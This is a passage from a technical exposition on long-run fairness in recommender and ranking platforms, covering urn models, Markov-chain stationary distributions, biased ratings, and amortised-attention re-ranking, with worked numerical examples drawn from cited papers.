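However, each new connection also benefits the person who received the suggestion. When both people are counted, 68.7 percent of the gains went to the majority, which implies that about 72 percent of the recipients who connected were majority members. Majority members received lists more often and connected with more of the people on them. Utility parity balances the gains within a list, but it doesn't affect who receives lists or how many connections each list produces. Minority members ended up with 2.6 more connections under utility parity than under no rule, but the gap between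 the groups still grew.

### The Pólya urn

To explain these results, Akpinar and colleagues analysed a simpler model based on the Pólya urn. In the basic version, as Gohar and colleagues describe it, someone draws a ball from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour. With six blue balls and four red ones, the chance of drawing blue is 60 percent. A blue draw raises it to 7 in 11, or 64 percent, so early luck has a lasting effect. A red draw lowers it, and the expected share of blue balls stays at 60 percent. The basic urn can therefore make groups unequal by chance, but it doesn't systematically increase the majority's share.

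The network version adds a preference for one's own group. Each member has one ball per connection, in the colour of their group, and the network grows like this:

1. A newcomer arrives, who belongs to the minority with a probability of 35 percent.
2. The platform draws a ball and suggests its owner, so well-connected members are more likely to come up.
3. The two people connect with a probability of, say, 70 percent if they belong to the same group and 30 percent if they don't.
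4. If they don't connect, the platform draws again until the newcomer has one connection. Both people then get a new ball.

With these numbers, the minority's share of all connections approaches 32.2 percent, which is less than its 35 percent share of members.

Under exposure parity, the platform first picks the minority with a probability of 35 percent and then draws a ball from the chosen group. The majority no longer gets extra suggestions for having more connections, but the minority's share still rises only to 33.3 percent. Of 100 newcomers, 65 belong to the majority, and about 12 of those connect with a minority member. Between 19 and 20 of the 35 minority newcomers also connect with one. Existing minority members therefore gain about 32 connections instead of 35. With the 35 connections that minority newcomers make, the minority receives about 67 of the 200 gains.

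Akpinar and colleagues show that the minority's share of connections can reach 35 percent if the platform filters suggestions according to the current distribution of connections. Once the share reaches that level, the platform passes on 30 percent of the same-group suggestions it draws and 70 percent of the cross-group ones, which exactly offsets people's preference for their own group. These figures correct a sign error in the paper's printed formula for majority newcomers. Members can still decline any suggestion, but the platform deliberately shows them people they are more likely to turn down.

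The urn model omits one source of bias, because each newcomer receives suggestions until they make exactly one connection. The simulation assumes that well-connected members receive suggestions more often and accept more of them. Akpinar and colleagues say that a platform should check both assumptions, since someone with a very large network might stop looking at suggestions. If they hold, suggesting people fairly is not enough, and the platform also has to help poorly connected members find others.

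### Balancing first impressions

The order in which people first see creators can also determine who builds an audience. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 creators and 49,500 users who all agreed on which creators were better. A user followed a recommended creator only if that creator was better than everyone the user already followed. Jaoua and colleagues called an outcome fair to the tenth-best creator, for instance, if that creator had one of the ten largest followings.

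In this model, someone who sees a weaker creator before a good one follows both, but someone who sees the good one first follows only that one. A creator who often appears after better ones therefore gains fewer followers purely because of the order, so equal exposure is not enough for fairness.

The proposed remedy balances the order in which users see creators in the first two rounds. The 100 creators form 9,900 ordered pairs, and the platform shows each pair to five users. The best creator then has 990 followers, the second-best 985 and the worst 495, so creators rank the same by followers as by quality. From the third round on, the platform can use any recommendation method.

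Over 20,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each, every creator got a fair outcome at least 80 percent of the time with this start. Without it, the worst-affected creator got one 57 percent of the time when the platform recommended creators in proportion to their followers, and 58 percent when it recommended them at random. Users found good creators about as quickly with this start as without it.

Jaoua and colleagues note that early results matter because good creators may give up if they attract few followers at first. Their simulation keeps all creators to the end, so it doesn't measure how many creators the remedy would keep from leaving.

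The remedy is much less effective on a platform with existing user activity. In a test starting from real MovieLens ratings of 100 film-noir titles, its advantage disappeared once the starting data included about 5 percent of the ratings, and with more data it was less fair than recommending by popularity. Some unfairness is permanent in this model. If everyone already follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will ever follow the second-best. Real users have different tastes and can change their minds, so old advantages may be easier to reverse than in the model.

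### Counting people who have left

An analyst has to decide whether people who have left still count. The choice can reverse the result, as the sellers from the start of this section show. These are their average monthly incomes over the two months:

| Who counts | Group A | Group B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers present in each month | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| Only sellers who stayed for both months | $80 | $100 | −$20 |
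| All sellers, per month present | $80 | $73 | $7 |
| All original sellers, with zero after leaving | $80 | $55 | $25 |
| All original sellers, with their last income carried forward | $80 | $60 | $20 |

A measure of what a group received from the platform over a period should include everyone present at the start and count their income as zero after they leave. Dividing each person's income by the number of months they were present measures only how well the platform paid them while they were there. Averaging only over those who stayed is the most misleading, because it excludes the people the platform served worst.

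Counting people who left as earning zero also has a weakness, since it treats a seller who retired or found better work the same as one who left because nobody saw their listings. Platforms seldom know why a seller left. Carrying forward each person's last income is a useful check because it shows what the gap would have been if they had stayed and earned the same amount. Group B is at least $20 behind under both assumptions, so that conclusion doesn't depend on why its members left.

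The report should also give each group's size and departure rate, here 0 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B. Comparing the exposure that leavers and stayers had received beforehand helps show whether the platform is losing mainly people with little exposure or losing people at random, which are different problems. Newcomers should have separate totals based on when they joined. Otherwise, extra exposure for new sellers when they launch could hide a decline among older ones.

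Short trials need care because a new algorithm changes the population only gradually. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) gives an example with two segments of users. A new algorithm raises the quality of recommendations from 0.25 to 0.44 for the badly served segment and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the well-served one. Average quality first rises from 0.625 to 0.637 but eventually falls to 0.611, because the badly served segment grows by a third as fewer of its members leave, while the other shrinks by 16 percent.

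Judged by averages, this would look like an improvement in a brief trial but a failure in a long one. Results for each segment would show that the gap in quality between the segments has almost halved, which neither average shows, and that the total number of users has fallen by 3.5 percent.

Analysts can estimate where group sizes are heading without waiting for them to settle. If arrivals and departure rates stay constant, a group's size settles at the number of people who join each month divided by the share who leave. If 100 people join each group every month, a group that loses 5 percent of its members a month settles at 2,000 members, and one that loses 10 percent settles at 1,000.

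## Computing long-run fairness from a stationary distribution

If an analyst can list every state a platform can be in, and the probabilities of moving between them, they can use a Markov chain to compute the long-run gap between groups exactly. A simulation can only estimate that gap from a limited number of random runs. The chain also gives the instantaneous gap, because each state has its own outcomes for the two groups.

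### From states to a long-run average

The calculation has four steps:

1. List the states, for example which group the rankings currently favour.
2. Work out each group's average outcome in each state, such as its exposure or income. Comparing the groups within a state gives the instantaneous measure.
3. Write the probability of moving from each state to every other in a table with one row per state. This is the transition matrix, P, and each of its rows adds up to 1.
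4. Find the stationary distribution, π, by solving π = πP with the entries of π adding up to 1. Then average each group's outcomes, weighting each state by its share of the time, and compare the groups.

Suppose a platform's rankings favour group A in state 1 and group B in state 2. The favoured group gets an average exposure of 0.9 and the other group gets 0.1. At each step, the platform switches to the other state with probability 0.01.

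In the long run, the chain leaves state 1 as often as it enters it, so π₁ × 0.01 = π₂ × 0.01, and the chain spends half its time in each state. Each group's long-run exposure is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The demographic parity ratio computed from these averages is 1, but the ratio at every step is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The chain stays in a state for an average of 1/0.01 = 100 steps before switching.

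The two groups' long-run exposure can also be unequal. If spells in state 2 ended with a probability of 0.02 instead, the equation would be π₁ × 0.01 = π₂ × 0.02, and the platform would spend two thirds of its time in state 1. Group A's exposure would be 0.63 and group B's 0.37, a B-to-A ratio of 0.58.

### When the long-run average does not depend on the start

A chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution. It has exactly one if the chain is irreducible, meaning that it can get from every state to every other. Each group's average outcome over time then approaches the stationary average, wherever the chain starts. If the chain is also aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state aren't limited to multiples of some number of steps greater than one, the probability of being in each state also approaches its stationary value.

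Changing the switching probability in the example shows what each condition does:

| Switching probability | Average spell | Long-run ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 1 |
| 0 | Endless | 0.11 |

If the switching probability is 1, the groups alternate at every step. The time average is still 0.5 for each, but the chain is periodic, so the starting state determines which group will be ahead at step 1,000. If the probability is 0, the chain is reducible, and the group that starts ahead stays ahead. The other rows have the same ratio, although their waits are very different.

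Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, connect these conditions with two ideas from civil-rights law. Equal treatment concerns a single pass through the feedback loop. Equal impact requires everyone to have the same long-run average, regardless of the starting conditions. The two can conflict, as when a lender offers $50,000 to everyone who has never defaulted. This treats people equally, but people with low incomes may default more often and lose access to credit. Limiting loans to three times a person's salary may help more of them to repay and build a credit history, although it treats people differently.

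In their simulation of 1,000 households from 2002 to 2020, the average default rates of three racial groups fell towards a similar level. Nineteen yearly steps can suggest convergence but can't establish it. Equal default rates also don't show that the groups had equal access to mortgages. *humancompatible.interconnect* (2025) extends the approach to linked systems, including two-sided markets, and treats a unique limiting distribution as a necessary condition for equal impact.

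Popularity can make the long-run average depend on where the chain starts. Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, model users whose attention to competing channels depends on other users' reactions and on each channel's current popularity and quality. If quality has no influence, one channel eventually gets everyone's attention. Each such monopoly is an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but never leave. A channel's long-run share is then either everything or nothing, so the useful quantity is its probability of gaining the monopoly from a given starting state. If quality has some influence on every user, and every channel has some quality, the chain has a single stationary distribution.

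The permanent unfairness in the simulation by Jaoua and colleagues also comes from absorbing states, which is why they argue for acting early.

### A model of biased ratings

Smit and Santos used a stationary distribution to study platforms on which customers rate service providers unfairly. Their model has 40 providers, 20 from a dominant group and 20 from a marginalised one, and an unlimited number of users. Every provider has a rating of Good or Bad, based on the latest job. Each interaction works as follows:

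1. The platform shows a user a list of k providers. At least k_G of them have a Good rating, and at least k_M of those belong to the marginalised group, if enough such providers exist. The platform fills the remaining places at random.
2. The user picks one provider at random, giving each Good provider a weight of 1 and each Bad one a weight of 1 − γ. If γ is 0, users ignore ratings, and if it is 1, they pick only Good providers when the list has any.
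3. The provider makes either a high or a low effort. A job pays 1.2, and high effort costs 1.
4. The user reports the effort, and the platform updates the rating. A marginalised provider who made a high effort gets a Bad rating anyway with probability ε, the rating bias.

A provider nets 0.2 per job with high effort and 1.2 with low effort, so high effort is worthwhile only if it brings in more than six times as many jobs. If γ is 0.8, users pick a Good provider five times as often as a Bad one on the same list. That isn't quite enough, so the platform also has to show Good providers more often.

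Providers adjust their behaviour by imitation. At each step, the model selects one provider at random. With probability 1/40, that provider switches between high and low effort regardless of payoffs. Otherwise, the provider compares payoffs with a random member of the same group and copies that member's effort with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔu)), where Δu is the other effort's payoff advantage. The paper sets β to 20, but the formula printed beside it gives 200. With a payoff advantage of 0.01, the chance of copying is 55 percent if β is 20 and 88 percent if it is 200.

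A state of the chain is the number of providers making a high effort in each group. Each number ranges from 0 to 20, so there are 21 × 21 = 441 states. At most one provider changes per step, so each row of the transition matrix has at most five nonzero entries. The random switches make the chain irreducible. Without them, a group whose members all behaved the same way could never change, because they would have nobody different to copy. The chain can also stay in the same state from one step to the next, which makes it aperiodic.

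Smit and Santos solve for the stationary distribution, use it to average each group's payoff over the 441 states, and compute the demographic parity ratio from the two averages. The payoffs within a state give the instantaneous ratio. For a list of ten with five guaranteed Good ratings, no places reserved for marginalised providers, ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.6, the model's rules give these results in three of the states:

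| Who makes a high effort | Share of jobs, marginalised / dominant | Payoff ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% / 50% | 1.00 |
| Only the dominant group | 14% / 86% | 1.00 |
| Everybody | 43% / 57% | 0.76 |

In the second row, marginalised providers get only one job in seven but keep 1.2 from each, while dominant providers keep 0.2. The higher payoff per job almost exactly offsets the smaller share of jobs, so the payoff ratio looks perfect even though marginalised providers get far less work. A high ratio is therefore informative only when both groups make a similar effort. Reporting each group's share of jobs as well would help.

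### Three regimes and a trade-off

Smit and Santos call a group "mostly cooperative" if all its members make a high effort more than half the time in the long run. Depending on the settings, the platform ends up in one of three regimes:

| Regime | Example, with k = 10 and k_M = 0 | Mostly cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| A | k_G = 0, γ = 0 | Neither group |
| B | k_G = 5, γ = 0.6, ε = 0.3 | Dominant group only |
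| C | k_G = 10, γ = 0.6, ε = 0.3 | Both groups |

In regime A, ratings have no effect, so no provider has a reason to make an effort. In regime B, effort is worthwhile for dominant providers but not for marginalised ones, who still get a Bad rating three times in ten. Filling the whole list with Good providers makes the reward large enough to justify effort by both groups.

If the platform reserves no places for marginalised providers, it faces a trade-off between user experience and fairness. Smit and Santos measure user experience by the long-run share of providers who make a high effort, which always rises with k_G. Within regime C, however, the payoff ratio starts to fall once k_G passes a certain point, because biased ratings then have more influence on who appears.

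To see why in a simplified case, suppose k = 20, ε = 0.15, γ = 0.8 and everyone makes a high effort. All 20 dominant providers have a Good rating, along with 17 of the 20 marginalised ones on average. If k_G is 20, only these 37 can appear, and the ratio is 17/20 = 0.85. If k_G is 0, the three providers with unfair ratings can appear too, each with a weight of 0.2, and the ratio rises to 17.6/20 = 0.88. But low effort would then earn about 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24 for every 0.20 from high effort, so providers would switch to low effort. Changing k_G alone can therefore raise the ratio only slightly before service gets worse.

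Reserving places works much better. With k_M = 3 in the same example, the platform first picks three marginalised providers with Good ratings. It then draws the other 17 from the remaining 34 Good providers, 20 dominant and 14 marginalised. On average, this draw picks 10 dominant and 7 marginalised providers, so each group ends up with ten places.

In line with the simplified calculation, the best k_M in the full model was 3 when γ was 0.8 and ε was 0.15. When Smit and Santos raised ε to 0.5, the best value rose to 9, compared with 10 in the simplified calculation. User experience hardly changed, since reserving places affects which Good providers appear but not how many. It fell only when bias was low and k_M was very high. Dominant providers then appeared mainly in the places filled at random, where a Bad rating did little harm, so they had less reason to make an effort.

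### Uncertain bias and the model's limits

A platform that overestimates the bias can do more harm than one that does nothing. In the simplified example, reserving ten places when only three are needed gives marginalised providers 12.6 of the 20 places. The ratio is then 0.59, compared with 0.85 when the platform reserves none.

Smit and Santos therefore tested what happens when a platform knows only a range for ε. The true value was 0.35, and the platform considered every value in a range around it equally likely. It chose k_G and k_M to maximise either the average payoff ratio over the range or the lowest one. The two goals led to almost the same results until the range was 0.525 wide, running from 0.09 to 0.61. Even when it was 0.7 wide, maximising the lowest ratio gave a better worst case and a better average than reserving no places. (The paper's text and the caption of its chart give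 different list lengths and rating sensitivities for this test.)

This is encouraging, but the true value was always in the middle of the range. The test doesn't cover a platform whose estimate is wrong in one direction, which might do worse.

The model also seems to understate the effect of biased ratings. It assumes that a marginalised provider who makes a high effort has a Bad rating with probability ε at any moment. But a rating changes only after a job, and providers with Bad ratings get fewer jobs, so they have to wait longer for a chance to recover. If they get a fifth as many jobs as Good providers and ε is 0.15, balancing the moves between the two ratings gives

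Good share × 0.15 = Bad share × 0.2 × 0.85.

Such providers would spend 47 percent of their time with a Bad rating instead of 15 percent. If the platform showed only Good providers, a provider unfairly rated Bad might never get another job.

Smit and Santos acknowledge other limits. The number of providers is fixed, although real providers join and leave. Users can't see a provider's group before choosing, though on real platforms they often can. Providers also never act collectively. The payoffs and the imitation rule are assumed rather than estimated from a platform's data. Each step gives one provider a chance to change behaviour, so it has no fixed length in days.

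The results cover only the long run, so they don't show how long either group spends behind the other. One could calculate this from the same transition matrix.

### Equal on average, unequal for generations

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* models two identical groups competing for places in a programme, such as a college, that has room for fewer than half of all applicants. Each applicant is a "high" or "low" type, and the programme admits high types first. Anyone admitted is a high type afterwards with probability p. Rejected high types stay high with a smaller probability q, and rejected low types stay low. The next generation starts with the resulting mix of types.

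If there are places for 30 percent of people and p is 0.9, the average share of high types settles at 0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent in both groups. But in any one generation, chance can give one group a much larger share of high types, who then take more of the places.

These gaps are largest when groups are small and places are scarce. In simulations with 100 people per group and places for a tenth of them, the largest gap in 100 generations averaged about 10 percentage points, although on average only about 9 percent of each group were high types. With ten people per group, at some point nearly all the high types came from the same group.

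Gaps last longer when the programme is more effective. The model's equations imply that, near the long-run average, the expected gap is multiplied by p(1 − α)/(1 − αp) each generation, where α is the share of people who get a place. With α at 0.3 and p at 0.9, this factor is 0.86, and the expected gap halves in about five generations. If p is 0.99, halving takes about 48 generations.

A second version gives a small advantage to people who don't get a place but belong to the group that is currently ahead, for example because they have more successful contacts. In the average equations, even a very small advantage produces a lasting gap between the groups. With α at 0.3, p at 0.9 and q at 0, an advantage of 15 percentage points in the chance of becoming a high type is enough to leave the other group with no high types.

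The paper describes such a gap as permanent, but the groups would still be perfectly equal under the stationary distribution. In a finite population, there is always a tiny chance that nobody succeeds in a given generation, which makes the groups equal again. Either group can then take the lead. Since the rules treat the groups identically, each is ahead half the time over an endless run. The groups take turns in the lead as in the two-state example, but here one group's lead could last far longer than any period of practical interest.

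### Unfair at first, fair later

A policy that leads to a fair stationary distribution can also be unfair before reaching it. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* starts from the desired long-run result and searches for a lending policy that leads to it. The simulations use credit data on white and African American borrowers, with scores in four categories. Each group has its own Markov chain, whose states are the score categories and whose transition probabilities depend on who gets loans.

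One policy maximised the bank's profit under the constraint that creditworthy applicants in both groups had nearly the same chance of a loan in the long run. The search also required both chains to be irreducible and aperiodic. The policy led to the same final distribution from all ten random starting distributions, though the path and the time taken varied.

With the real starting data, the large early gap in access to loans appeared at all four levels of long-run unfairness that the researchers allowed. The groups' chances of repaying also differed widely during those 20 steps. In one comparison, a policy designed to improve people's ability to repay had less accumulated unfairness than the policy with the fairness condition for about the first 40 steps, and much more after that. Someone who stopped the evaluation at step 30 would have chosen the policy that was fairer to people who needed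 a loan in that period but less fair in the long run.

The weight these findings deserve depends on the transition probabilities, which the researchers assumed. They gave every move between categories a nonzero probability, which guarantees a single stationary distribution but may not be realistic. They also describe scores as unchanged after a default in the main text, but in the appendix tables 90 percent of defaulters move to the lowest category.

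Another test estimated the probabilities from 50,000 simulated records in which lenders had approved one group far less often than the other. The resulting policy still converged, but it was less fair than one based on the true probabilities. A platform's records have similar gaps for the providers it rarely shows.

### Checking convergence and the starting state

Before relying on a long-run ratio, an analyst should calculate what happens on the way there from the platform's current state. Multiplying the starting distribution by the transition matrix once gives the probabilities for the next step, and repeating this gives every later step. In the two-state example, suppose group A starts ahead:

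| Steps | Expected gap after that many steps | Typical gap between the groups' running averages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The middle column is an average over many imaginary platforms, some with group A ahead and some with group B. It shrinks by 2 percent per step, so it halves about every 34 steps. After 1,000 steps, the starting state no longer helps to predict which group is ahead. The last column uses the root mean square to describe a single platform's record, which evens out far more slowly. After 1,000 steps, one group could normally have averaged 0.62 and the other 0.38.

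The expected gaps from every step add up to a total lead of 0.8/0.02 = 40 units of exposure for group A. This lead never disappears, because the expected gap approaches zero without changing sign. The long-run average gap is still zero, so a platform that considers this lead unfair has to correct it separately.

For larger chains, the eigenvalues of the transition matrix show how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. The largest eigenvalue is always 1. In an irreducible, aperiodic chain, the second largest in absolute value determines the eventual rate, and in the example it is 0.98. A value very close to 1 suggests that some states last a long time.

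Proofs of convergence often give no useful bound on how long convergence takes. Ravazzi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the convergence time of their popularity model, but for 20 users and three channels, with quality given a weight of 0.1, the limit is over 10^60 steps. The true time may be far shorter. They also showed that if quality has little weight, the chain spends nearly all its time in monopolies and occasionally moves from one to another. A short simulation could therefore stay in one monopoly throughout and appear to have converged. This is easier to detect with several runs started from very different states, including one for each group in which that group is far behind.

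A platform can shorten these monopolies by giving every channel some exposure regardless of its popularity. In this model, doing so also removes the absorbing states that exist when quality has no influence. The average length of a monopoly then has an upper limit roughly proportional to 1/(γ + η), where γ is here the weight on quality and η is the share of popularity-based exposure that the platform sets aside. If γ is 0.01, raising η from 0 to 0.09 would cut that limit by about 90 percent.

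The convergence time, like the window, should be short compared with how long people stay. In the two-state example, an average spell lasts a little over three months if each step is a day, and more than eight years if each step is a month. With monthly steps, a provider who joins while their group is behind and leaves after a year has an 89 percent chance of never seeing the group ahead.

The stationary distribution describes a real platform only if the transition probabilities stay roughly constant. Ravazzi and colleagues examined the weekly views of 21 French news channels on YouTube from June 2020 to July 2023. Most channels' average share of views settled, but those of *Le Parisien* and *Le HuffPost* kept drifting. The steady averages are weak evidence that the probabilities stayed roughly constant, because any running average gets smoother as it covers more weeks. After 150 weeks, one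 more week cannot move a channel's average share by even one percentage point. Comparing the first year's average with the third year's would be a better test.

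## Re-ranking each request to even out accumulated attention

A platform can record how much exposure each provider has received and reorder the next list to make up for any shortfall. Biega and colleagues developed such a method in 2018, aiming for fairness between individuals. They call exposure "attention" and the ranked people or items "subjects".

### Attention received and attention deserved

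For each ranking, Biega and colleagues scale the attention of all positions to add up to 1, and do the same with the relevance of all subjects. Let A_i be subject i's total attention over a series of rankings, and R_i the subject's total relevance. The series has equity of amortised attention if A_i / R_i is the same for everyone. Since both totals add up to the number of rankings, that ratio has to be 1. R_i is therefore the attention that subject i deserves, and the unfairness of the series is

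|A_1 − R_1| + |A_2 − R_2| + … + |A_n − R_n|.

Suppose three subjects are equally relevant and the top position gets all the attention. Each subject then deserves a third of the attention from each ranking.

| Rankings so far | Attention if they take turns | Deserved by each | Unfairness if they take turns | Unfairness if the order never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 | 4/3 |
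| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 | 8/3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

With n equally relevant subjects, unfairness after t rankings of the cycle is 2t(n − t)/n. For 100 subjects, it rises to 50 after 50 rankings and returns to zero after 100. With a fixed order, it would be 198 after 100 rankings.

Scaling every request to the same total ensures that exposure proportional to merit at each step is also proportional overall, which rules out one form of Simpson's paradox. It also makes a subject's merit depend on the other subjects competing for the request. A subject earns a claim to half a unit if it is one of two equally relevant subjects, but only a hundredth if it is one of a hundred.

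### Choosing the next order

Biega and colleagues re-rank one request at a time, because a platform doesn't know what users will search for next. They use an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. The variable X_ij is 1 if subject i goes in position j and 0 otherwise. Each placement has a cost of

|A_i + w_j − (R_i + r_i)|,

where A_i and R_i are the totals before this request, w_j is the position's share of attention and r_i is the subject's relevance to the request. The cost is the gap that the subject would have after the new ranking.

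The program finds the order with the lowest total cost that meets a minimum quality. The discounted cumulative gain of the top k places must be at least θ times that of the original ranking. If θ is 1, only subjects with equal relevance can swap places, and if θ is 0, any order is possible. In the example above, putting the first subject on top again in the second ranking has a cost of 8/3, while putting either of the others on top has a cost of 4/3.

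The number of variables is the square of the number of subjects, so a search covering the study's 3,944 Boston listings would need more than 15 million. Biega and colleagues therefore shortlist 100 candidates. They take the k most relevant subjects, so that at least one order meets the quality limit, and add the subjects with the largest shortfalls to fill the remaining places. This reduces the program to 10,000 variables.

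The totals also depend on every earlier user's list, so the platform needs a central record of people's preferences. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking* (Sun, Pentyala and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having each user's device solve the program. Servers hold the totals in encrypted pieces and add random noise to the gaps before sending them to the device. In tests on three real datasets, this made exposure fairer without extra loss of ranking quality.

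### Experiments with ties, ratings and quality limits

Biega and colleagues first tested the method on 100 artificial subjects. When all were equally relevant and the top position received all the attention, unfairness returned to zero every 100 rankings. The quality limit made no difference because swapping equally relevant subjects doesn't lower ranking quality.

When relevance fell exponentially, the program could not improve on the original order at any θ of 0.5 or more. This is because if relevance halves at each rank, the top subject has a score of 1/2 and the second a score of 1/4. Putting the second subject first gives a quality of (2^0.25 − 1)/(2^0.5 − 1), or 46 percent of the original, which is below the limit even at θ = 0.5. When attention also halved from one position to the next, the original order was already almost fair, and an occasional reordering kept unfairness low at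 any θ below 1.

When relevance fell linearly, every quality limit increased unfairness, although values of θ below 0.8 still produced less unfairness than the original order. A quality limit on each ranking can permanently exclude people from attention. Suppose relevance falls in equal steps from 100 to 1 before scaling, the top position takes all the attention and θ is 0.6. Only the 40 most relevant subjects can come first, so the other 60 never get any attention, although together they deserve 36 percent of it.

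As an alternative, Biega and colleagues mention limiting the average loss over many rankings. That would solve the problem here, because giving each subject first place in proportion to relevance would keep average quality at 67 percent of the original, which satisfies an average limit of 0.6.

The main test on real data used Airbnb listings, with guests' review ratings as relevance. One version repeated the ranking by overall rating 20,000 times. Another cycled 3,000 times through seven rankings, each based on a different rating, such as cleanliness or location. The original order was far from fair. If only the first five places get attention, and each gets half as much as the one above it, the top listing gets 52 percent, while the average listing in Geneva deserves 0.06 percent.

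When only first place received attention and the quality limit was loose enough, unfairness came close to zero once per cycle. Each cycle took as many rankings as there were listings, which was 1,728 in Geneva, 3,944 in Boston and 4,529 in Hong Kong. Many listings had the same rating, so the program could start by rotating the top-rated listings through first place without making the rankings worse for users. Using seven ratings worked even better, partly because a listing's position varied from one ranking to the next.

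The shortlist sometimes filled up with listings that had large shortfalls but were not relevant enough to come first under the quality limit. The program then fell back on the most relevant listings, and unfairness grew steadily until more relevant listings had built up large enough shortfalls to make the shortlist. In one Boston run, this took until about the 17,000th ranking.

Even with a perfect cycle, a listing could wait 39 days for its turn if Boston had 100 such searches a day. The wait is longer for subjects who are rarely relevant. Biega and colleagues also ranked people who had answered questions on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, for about 20,000 searches. Each person appeared in relatively few rankings, so evening out attention took longer. A platform can make up for the attention a person has missed only when someone searches for a topic that person has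 written about.

### Taking turns or drawing lots

The method of Singh and Joachims also uses several orders, but draws one at random for each request. A linear program first chooses the probability of each item appearing at each rank, so that expected quality is as high as possible while meeting a fairness condition. The Birkhoff–von Neumann decomposition then turns this table of probabilities into a set of ordinary rankings, each with a probability of being shown. For N items, (N − 1)² + 1 rankings are always enough.

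For the three equally relevant subjects, three orders are enough, each with a different subject on top and a probability of one third. A platform that takes turns could use the same three lists. Their accumulated unfairness compares as follows:

| Rankings | Order never changes | Random draw, on average | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 300 | 400 | 19.5 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 40,000 | 195 | 0 |

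With random draws, the total gap grows, but more slowly than the number of rankings. As a share of all the attention given out, it falls from 6.5 percent after 300 rankings to 0.65 percent after 30,000. Expected and accumulated exposure therefore give nearly the same shares when there are many independent draws and earlier draws don't affect later relevance scores. A feedback loop breaks the second condition because lucky early draws can raise a subject's later scores.

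Only the draws in which a subject could gain attention count toward evening out that subject's total. *What's in a Query* gives a bound on how far this total is likely to stray from its expected value. If the expected total is 1,000 units of attention, the chance of being off by 20 percent or more is below one in ten million. If it is only 10 units, the bound guarantees nothing. Singh and Joachims also suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list. Exposure then evens out across users rather than across one person's repeated searches.

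Drawing lots has the advantage of being fair within each kind of request. Diaz and colleagues require that, for a given request, items of the same relevance grade have the same expected exposure. They object that adding up attention across requests could lead a system to compensate items in the wrong searches. For example, a platform might make up for giving a dentist too little attention in searches for "dentist" by giving them more in searches for "orthodontist", where it is worth less to the dentist and the users.

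If expected attention is proportional to relevance in every request, the expected totals are proportional too. Diaz and colleagues' rule doesn't guarantee that, because an ideal ranking always puts higher grades above lower ones. If only the top position gets attention, a single subject with a slightly higher grade than the rest would receive all of it.

Sometimes no random draw can make exposure proportional to relevance within a single request. If two candidates have relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithmic weights allow a split of exposure no more unequal than 61 to 39, so the weaker candidate gets at least 39% when its proportional share is 10%. Singh and Joachims suggest adding other items to the list, which widens the range of possible splits. A method that tracks accumulated attention can also correct the balance in later requests if the candidates face different competition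 there.

### Relevance scores as a measure of merit

Both approaches take relevance scores as given. Suppose two groups of 50 people are equally suitable, but biased ratings make everyone in group B score 20 percent too low. If attention exactly matches the scores, the unfairness measure is zero, even though group B gets 44 percent of the attention instead of 50.

This example limits the claim by Biega and colleagues that equity between individuals guarantees equity between groups. The guarantee holds only if the scores are fair to both groups.

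In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) simulated clicks on two artificial datasets and a collection of Wikipedia articles, then estimated relevance from those clicks after correcting for position bias. The estimates were stable, and items with higher true relevance had higher estimates on average. But across individual items, the correlation between true and estimated relevance was only 0.09 to 0.27, which is too weak for dividing attention among them in exact proportion to relevance.

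The groups' average scores were much more accurate. On the Wikipedia data, their ratio was 1.02 when it should have been 1.04. This suggests click data can support fairness between groups better than fairness between individuals. However, the simulated users responded only to an item's position and relevance. Real users may also favour one group, and *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) looks at how such a preference affects clicks.

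Proportionality also requires a meaningful zero. A five-star host deserves 1.25 times as much attention as a four-star host if the scale starts at zero stars. Sun and colleagues first subtract the lowest possible score, so on a scale from one to five stars, the five-star host deserves 1.33 times as much. Neither choice follows from the ratings, so the platform has to decide which score means that someone deserves no attention.

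### Finding the people who are furthest behind

In the three-subject example, total unfairness is 4/3 after the first ranking and again after the second. After the first, two subjects are each short by 1/3. After the second, one subject has missed out twice and is short by 2/3. The total doesn't reflect this difference, and Biega and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't depend on how unfairness is distributed.

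The program also gives no priority to people with larger shortfalls, because the sum falls by one unit whether a top place goes to someone who is 25 units short or someone who is one unit short. The shortlist does give them some priority. Someone 25 units behind may need the attention much sooner, for the reasons that make delayed compensation an ethical question.

*What's in a Query*, which Biega co-wrote in 2025, addresses this by minimising the largest gap for any individual instead of the sum of the gaps. On data about 6,200 doctors, this reduced the largest gap by 70 percent, compared with 28 percent for the original method. On a set of Wikipedia articles, both methods reduced it by 69 percent. The original method achieved a smaller sum, so protecting the person furthest behind can leave others with larger gaps.

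The paper also proves that no group's average gap can exceed the largest individual gap. Limiting individual unfairness therefore also limits group unfairness, again assuming that the scores are right. The gap between groups can still grow within that limit. In one artificial dataset, group unfairness rose by 36 percent under the new method and fell by 39 percent under the old one, but the pattern was reversed in the doctor data.

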